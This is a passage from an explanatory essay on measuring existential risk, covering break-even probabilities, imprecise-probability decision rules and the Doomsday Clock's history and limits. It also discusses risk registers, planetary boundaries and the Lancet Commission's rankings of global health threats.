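The $10 billion measure breaks even at a risk of about 1 in 80,000, so the government does not need to know whether the risk is 0.1% or 10%. The $10 trillion measure breaks even at 1.25%, so the government should buy it only if it thinks the risk is higher. A charity that could save a life elsewhere for $5,000 would break even on the cheaper measure at 0.25%, so it would need to tell 0.1% from 1%. Ord's order-of-magnitude estimates are precise enough for some decisions and useless for others, depending on how close the estimate is to the break-even point.

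The effect of the measure is often harder to judge than the risk. If there is a 60% chance that it lowers the risk by 10% and a 40% chance that it raises it by 10%, the average reduction is 2%, and every cost per life in the table is five times as high. A better estimate of the risk would not help the government decide whether the measure does more good than harm.

In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) criticises calculations that count future generations but leave out the risks that remain after a measure has taken effect. If the risk is *r* in every century, humanity can expect to survive (1 − *r*)/*r* more centuries, which is 9 if *r* is 10% and 999 if *r* is 0.1%. Removing this century's risk entirely adds exactly one century to either figure, and cutting this century's risk by a tenth adds a tenth of a century, whatever *r* is. Someone who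 values each century equally and expects the risk to stay constant would therefore gain nothing from knowing whether *r* is 0.1% or 10%.

### Ranges and the rules they need

A person who cannot choose between 0.1% and 10% can use the whole range, which philosophers call an imprecise probability. The table again values a life at $1 million, so extinction would be a loss of $8,000 trillion. The $10 trillion measure is then worth its cost at the top of the range but not at the bottom, so the person also needs a rule for deciding whether to fund it.

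| Rule | Decision on the $10 trillion measure |
|---|---|
| Treat 0.1%, 1% and 10% as equally likely and use the average, 3.7% | Buy |
| Choose the option whose worst expected loss is smaller | Buy ($730 trillion against $800 trillion) |
| Choose the option with the smaller possible regret | Buy ($9.2 trillion against $70 trillion) |
| Change policy only if the change is better across the whole range | Do not buy |
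| Reject an option only if the other is better across the whole range | Either is allowed |

"Regret" here means how much worse an option turns out than the alternative would have. If the top of the range were 1% instead of 10%, every rule would reject the measure, since it would lose money at every probability in the range. The rule based on the worst expected loss depends especially on the upper limit, which is usually the hardest number to justify. In the 2009 study of climate tipping points, for example, the combined upper bounds were 100%.

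Rules of this kind can also let a tiny chance of an enormous loss outweigh everything else, a problem Narayanan and Kapoor compare to Pascal's wager. An analyst can then justify almost any sacrifice by assuming a large enough loss.

Policy analysts use the term "deep uncertainty" when people cannot agree on the probabilities or even on a model. A common response is to look for measures that do acceptably well under every plausible assumption. The $10 billion measure does so for the government in the example. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly recommend policies that suit a range of risk estimates and would help even if the risk were negligible. This approach fails when a government has to consider an expensive measure that would be worthwhile only if the risk is high.

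### Separating likelihood from confidence

A range can be wide because the world is unpredictable or because people know little about it. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, illustrates the difference with a die. You have seen three of its sides, one with a star and two blank, and the other three could show anything. At least one of the six sides has a star, so what Lohn calls the Belief in a star is 1/6. At most four sides could have one, so its Plausibility is 4/6. Someone who ignored the unseen sides would put the probability at 1/3.

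Lohn applies this to the eight-week study of AI risk, in which the sceptics began with a median of 0.1% and the concerned group with 25%. The two groups could have agreed on how strong the evidence for catastrophe was.

| | Evidence for catastrophe | Evidence against | Unknown | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.05% | 49.95% | 50% | 0.1% |
| Concerned group | 0.05% | 0.15% | 99.8% | 25% |

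The probability is the evidence for catastrophe divided by all the evidence for and against. Lohn made up the entries to fit the two medians because nobody had asked the participants these questions. If the entries were right, the two sides should argue about the reasons to expect safety and about how much they don't know.

The arithmetic is less convincing when Lohn combines experts' judgments. Suppose one expert assigns 15% to a catastrophe and another assigns 20%. If both leave the rest unassigned because they don't know, their combined Belief in a catastrophe is 32%. If both assign the rest to there being no catastrophe, it is 3% or 4.2%, depending on the formula. Lohn admits that the methods can give strange results and that experts would still be quantifying the unknowable. Asking separately how strong the evidence is for and against a catastrophe is useful even without the formulas.

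The IPCC separates the two kinds of uncertainty by rating confidence and likelihood on different scales. Confidence in a finding ranges from very low to very high, depending on the quality of the evidence and how far experts agree. On the likelihood scale, "likely" means at least 66% and "exceptionally unlikely" means at most 1%. Readers can then distinguish a small probability that scientists understand well from one that is close to a guess.

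That likelihood scale is too coarse for existential risk. Nuclear war and asteroids would both count as exceptionally unlikely to cause an existential catastrophe, although Ord's estimate for nuclear war is a thousand times his estimate for asteroids. But researchers could attach the confidence ratings to ordinary numbers, such as 1 in a million with high confidence for asteroids and 1 in 10 with low confidence for AI. A government could then use the rating to judge how much the estimate might change if it paid for more research before acting.

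### Conditional forecasts and smaller events

People often give a single probability without specifying what they assume will be done about the danger. One reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay imagined that humanity was certain to deflect any dangerous asteroid. The chance of extinction by asteroid would then be about zero, but it would be wrong to conclude that nobody needs to pay for asteroid defence. The reader thought the problem was worse for AI, because companies make their systems more controllable as part of ordinary product development, which leaves no clear "do nothing" scenario for comparison.

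Paired conditional forecasts, like those in the 2025 biosecurity study, avoid much of this problem. They estimate the risk with and without a safeguard, and a government deciding whether to adopt the safeguard needs to know the difference. Critics who accept Popper's argument have less reason to object to these forecasts, though the forecasters still have to guess what else will change.

Forecasters can also be scored on smaller events that might lead to a catastrophe. Harford notes that the Forecasting Research Institute's dashboard of AI forecasts includes disasters that kill a thousand people, which may reveal something about larger ones. Narayanan and Kapoor likewise accept forecasts of AI milestones, provided the milestones matter. On one Metaculus question they found, more than 1,300 forecasters gave a combined 96% probability that machines would match human intelligence before 2040.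 They agreed with the forecast but thought it meant little for policy, because the question defined intelligence by performance on graduate exams.

Data on small events leave the largest uncertainty, which is how likely a small event is to grow into a catastrophe. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal argues that such data are mostly unreliable for events large enough to threaten extinction, and that any trend in deaths from AI would describe today's systems instead of the future ones people fear. Suppose a forecaster expects 20 deadly AI accidents by 2035 and gives each a 1 in 1,000 chance of growing into a global catastrophe. The forecaster can check the number of accidents in 2035, but if all 20 happen and stay small, the rule of three excludes only chances above about 15% per accident, so the record could not distinguish 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 10.

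## The Doomsday Clock and other indicators without probabilities

Some measures of danger do not use probabilities. The best known is the Doomsday Clock, a picture of a clock face on which midnight stands for catastrophe. Scientists who had helped build the first atomic bombs founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1945, and the Clock first appeared on its cover in 1947.

### How the Bulletin sets the Clock

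Martyl Langsdorf, the artist who drew the Clock, put the hands at seven minutes to midnight because "it suited my eye", according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The Doomsday Clock Through Time*. At first the magazine's editor, Eugene Rabinowitch, decided whether to move them, according to an account on the website TRANSCEND. Since 1973 a board has made the decision, and its members now specialise in nuclear risk, climate change and new technologies. They set the Clock once a year, after consulting a second board that includes eight Nobel laureates.

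Lifehacker Australia's *How the Doomsday Clock works* (2018) says that the Clock covered only nuclear weapons until climate change was added in 2007. However, the 1980 announcement also cited "crises of resources" and growing irrationality in world politics.

The Clock was furthest from midnight in December 1991, when the Bulletin's directors moved the hand from 10 minutes to 17 because the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed to cut their long-range nuclear weapons and had taken most of their missiles and bombers off high alert. The original design covered only the last 15 minutes before midnight, and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *A new era* (1991) described the Clock as being "in a new region".

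The clock was last set on 27 January 2026, at 85 seconds to midnight, the closest so far. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026), the board mainly blames Russia, China, the United States and other major countries for becoming more aggressive and nationalistic. It also cites three conflicts involving nuclear powers, the approaching end of the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, record carbon dioxide levels, mirror bacteria, and the use of AI by armed forces and possibly by designers of new pathogens. Talker News' *Will the Doomsday Clock tick closer to midnight in 2027?* (2026) gives January 2027 as the expected date of the next announcement.

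### Why a setting is not a probability

A probability must refer to a specific event and period, and the Doomsday Clock does not specify either. In 1953, midnight meant atomic explosions "from Moscow to Chicago". In the 2026 statement, the board refers to "catastrophe", "global disaster" and "existential risks" without saying which of them midnight represents, so a war that killed 10 million people and one that killed everyone might both count. The board also does not say how much real time a minute represents. In 1949, after the first Soviet nuclear test, the Bulletin said it was not advising Americans to expect bombs "a month or year from now".

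In two annual announcements before 2017, the board called the probability of global catastrophe "very high" but gave no number. Readers could disagree about what that phrase means as widely as Sherman Kent's colleagues disagreed about "serious possibility".

The Clock also has no fixed scale. The table shows two possible ways to convert its settings into levels of danger. The first uses the share of the original 15-minute dial that the hand has crossed. The second assumes that danger doubles when the time to midnight halves, and sets the 1947 level at 1.

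| Year | Setting | Share of the dial crossed | Danger compared with 1947 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1947 | 7 minutes | 53% | 1 |
| 1953 | 2 minutes | 87% | 3.5 |
| 1963 | 12 minutes | 20% | 0.6 |
| 1991 | 17 minutes | −13% | 0.4 |
| 2018 | 2 minutes | 87% | 3.5 |
| 2020 | 100 seconds | 89% | 4.2 |
| 2023 | 90 seconds | 90% | 4.7 |
| 2026 | 85 seconds | 91% | 4.9 |

Neither reading is official. On the first, the danger was below zero in 1991 and has hardly changed since 2018. On the second, the danger is now 12 times as high as in 1991 and about 40% higher than in 2018.

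The change of units makes comparisons even harder. The board moved the hand by half a minute in 2017 and began counting in seconds in 2020. The Associated Press' *'Doomsday Clock' moves closer to midnight over threats from nuclear weapons* (2026) attributes the switch to the speed of world events. The moves have also become smaller, from two minutes in 2015 to one second in 2025. The board told readers to take even a one-second move as a sign of extreme danger, but under the table's second interpretation it is an increase of about 1%.

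### Criticisms and the Bulletin's defence

No event can prove a clock setting wrong. If fifty peaceful years follow, the board can say that people heeded the warning or were lucky. A single forecast of 10% is nearly as hard to disprove, but researchers can score the forecaster's other probabilities. They cannot score even a long series of clock settings, and can check only the facts in the board's statements, such as its claim that carbon dioxide has reached 150% of its pre-industrial level.

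Combining the hazards in one setting hides changes that offset one another. Ord judged that the risk from climate change fell between 2020 and 2024 and the risk from nuclear war rose. The hand moved ten seconds closer to midnight over those years, but the setting alone does not show that the two risks moved in opposite directions. Adding new hazards also weakens comparisons with the past. In 2020 the board called the world more dangerous than at the height of the Cold War, but it was counting dangers that the Cold War settings had mostly left out.

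Critics most often bring up the Cuban Missile Crisis. The Clock stood at seven minutes to midnight throughout October 1962, then moved back to twelve in 1963. Steven Pinker, who calls the Clock a propaganda stunt in *Enlightenment Now* (2018), points out that it was further from midnight in 1962 than in the much calmer 2007. UnHerd's *It's time for the doom mongers to clock off* (2020), also critical, accepts that the crisis ended too quickly for the Clock to respond, and that nobody at the Bulletin could have known how close a Soviet submarine had come to using a nuclear weapon.

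That is a fair excuse for not moving the hand during the crisis. The 1963 move is also defensible if the Clock is meant to show lasting conditions, because the superpowers had just signed a treaty banning atmospheric nuclear tests. But a Clock that shows only lasting conditions misses short periods of high risk, which may account for much of the danger of nuclear war. During the Norwegian rocket alarm of January 1995, the Clock stood at 17 minutes, its safest setting ever. The board moved it to 14 minutes that December.

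The accusation of political bias has less support. The American Spectator's *The Doomsday Clock Is Running on Politics, Not Science* repeats a complaint from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, that the board made no comparable move in 2016, when North Korea tested two nuclear devices and Barack Obama was president. But the board had moved the hand from five minutes before midnight to three in January 2015, also under Obama, and moved it again in January 2017, at its first setting after the second test. The board does take sides on policy. In its 2026 statement, it urges Congress to reject President Trump's "war on renewable energy", which gives opponents an easy reason to dismiss the rest of the statement.

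The Bulletin defends the Clock as a warning. A description of its work reposted in Sam Heydt's *Bulletin of Atomic Energy interview on Doomsday Clock* (2022) calls the Clock "an educational tool" that helps the public quickly grasp the danger. Rabinowitch put the magazine's purpose more bluntly, as "scaring men into rationality". Given that purpose, the Clock should be judged mainly by whether it changes what people do. It gets attention every January, but the hand has been within three minutes of midnight since 2015, and a warning repeated every year gives governments little help in deciding when to act.

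### Comparing the Clock with other evidence

Nobody seems to have compared the Clock's movements systematically with experts' probabilities. The economist Joel Slemrod came closest to a statistical test in 1986, when he used the setting to represent Americans' fear of nuclear war. He found that they saved less of their income when the hand was nearer midnight, as Chow and colleagues' argument about interest rates would imply. This is evidence about fear rather than actual danger, and the board and the savers may have been reacting to the same news.

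Hellman thought that Russia's invasion of Ukraine had raised the annual risk of nuclear war from about 1% to about 17%. In January 2023, largely because of the war, the board moved the Clock from 100 seconds to 90. If danger is inversely proportional to the time left, that is an 11% increase. Anyone who used the Clock to track nuclear risk would have seen almost no change, but Hellman's figure is only one person's judgement, so it does not show that the board reacted too little.

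The number of nuclear warheads has fallen while the Clock has moved closer to midnight. The world had about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s, when the Clock stood at three minutes, and has about 12,000 now. A smaller arsenal doesn't necessarily make war less likely, since false alarms and crises can still start one, but it does limit the damage a war can do. The Clock's single reading cannot show likelihood and damage separately.

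### Perceived risks and national registers

For the 2026 edition of the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report*, more than 1,300 influential people from business, government, universities and other organisations rated the severity of 33 risks. Economic conflict between states ranked first over the next two years, and extreme weather ranked first over the next ten. Harmful effects of AI ranked 30th over two years and 5th over ten. The Forum counts anything that would harm a significant share of the world's economy, population or natural resources, so the rankings don't measure the risk of extinction.

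The rankings follow events closely. In the January 2020 edition, when Covid was already spreading in China, infectious diseases ranked tenth for impact and did not make the top ten for likelihood. A year later they ranked first for impact and fourth for likelihood. The Forum has since stopped asking about likelihood. Its survey would be a poor source of early warning, but it is useful for finding neglected hazards, because a danger that forecasters consider serious and leaders rank low may need more attention.

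National risk registers are closer to forecasts. The British government has published one since 2008. For each risk, officials describe a reasonable worst case and place it in one of five bands for likelihood, from under 0.2% to over 25%. The likelihood covers five years for accidents and natural hazards and two years for deliberate attacks. The worst case for a pandemic, for example, has 840,000 deaths in Britain and is in the 5–25% band.

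These bands suit emergency planners preparing for floods and power cuts, but they cannot separate the hazards in Ord's table. His estimate of 1 in 30 a century for engineered pandemics comes to about 0.17% over five years, and his estimate for asteroids comes to 0.000005%, yet both fall in the lowest band. The impact scale has a similar problem at the top. Its highest band for deaths starts just above 1,000, so a disaster that killed 2,000 people would get the same score for deaths as one that killed everyone in Britain. Officials can also put a risk in the wrong band or underestimate its worst case, as they did for new infectious diseases in 2017.

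### Planetary boundaries

The planetary boundaries framework measures physical conditions. In 2009 Johan Rockström and colleagues identified nine processes that keep the Earth roughly as it has been for the past 11,700 years, when people developed farming and cities. They include the climate, the ozone layer, fresh water and the flow of nitrogen and phosphorus. The scientists proposed limits for most of them, such as 350 parts per million for carbon dioxide, which is now over 420. By 2023 humanity had crossed six of the nine boundaries, and an assessment in 2025 added a seventh, ocean acidification.

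Anyone can check these measurements, and they can improve. The ozone layer is back within its boundary over most of the world because a treaty phased out the chemicals damaging it. The positions of the boundaries are more open to dispute. Rockström and colleagues deliberately set them at the cautious end of the range where danger might begin, and critics object that some of the processes, such as changes in land use, have no known global threshold. Crossing a boundary raises the chance of large and perhaps irreversible changes. However, the framework does not include a date for those changes or a probability that civilisation would collapse as a result, so the seven crossed boundaries cannot be converted into a level of existential risk.

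### The Lancet Commission

In October 2026 a commission set up by the medical journal *The Lancet* ranked global threats by how much health better policy could save. It measures this in disability-adjusted life-years (DALYs), each of which is one year of healthy life lost to illness, disability or early death. Covid caused about half a billion DALYs. For each threat, the commission compares a plausible best case with a plausible worst case from 2025 to 2100, according to the World Health Summit's *Launch of the Findings from the Lancet Commission*.

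The commission identified 17 threats. Dockrill (2026) reports in *Experts Identified The Gravest Health Threats Facing Humanity* that it judged two of them to have "extinction potential": nuclear war followed by famine, and malicious AI, including its use to create biological weapons. The other 15 are mostly familiar problems such as smoking, air pollution and natural pandemics. Obesity has the largest avoidable burden, at 23.1 billion disability-adjusted life years (DALYs).

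The commission did not produce a new probability, although Cribb (2026), in *Human extinction ‘now possible’ doctors warn*, calls its work the first international scientific study to project the likelihood of human extinction this century. Anderson (2026), in *Is The World Ending?*, traces the commission's figures for extinction from AI, 0.4% from superforecasters and 3% from AI specialists, to the 2022 tournament. Cribb also says that AI experts collectively put the risk at 10%, which matches neither figure. The 10% may come from another source, such as the 2023 survey of AI researchers, where it was the median for loss of control.

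Measuring extinction in DALYs makes it look smaller than many people would expect. If nine billion people each lost an average of 40 healthy years, the total would be 360 billion DALYs. A 0.4% chance of that is an expected loss of 1.4 billion, and a 3% chance is 10.8 billion, less than half the figure for obesity. The comparison is rough, because the obesity figure is the gap between two scenarios rather than an expected loss. Extinction looks small mainly because DALYs leave out everyone who would never be born, so someone who cares about humanity's long-term prospects would reject the ranking even if every number were right.

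### What a number adds

An indicator can include hazards that nobody knows how to quantify. The Bulletin's board cited mirror bacteria as one reason for the 2026 setting, while the Lancet Commission left them out because, as Dockrill explains, it was too early to estimate the danger. An indicator based on measurements can also show within a few years whether conditions are getting better or worse, which forecasts of extinction by 2100 cannot do, since the median may change only because different people answered.

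But a Clock setting of 85 seconds to midnight can't be used in a calculation. A government deciding whether to buy a $10 trillion safeguard needs to know whether the risk is above the break-even point, and it can't learn that from the Clock. Nor can it use the Clock to decide whether the next dollar should go to nuclear treaties or laboratory safety, or to work out how many seconds a new treaty should move the hand. Two people who would set the Clock at 85 seconds and at five minutes may even agree about the danger, whereas two people who put a risk at 1% and 10% can go through their assumptions step by step and find the source of their disagreement.
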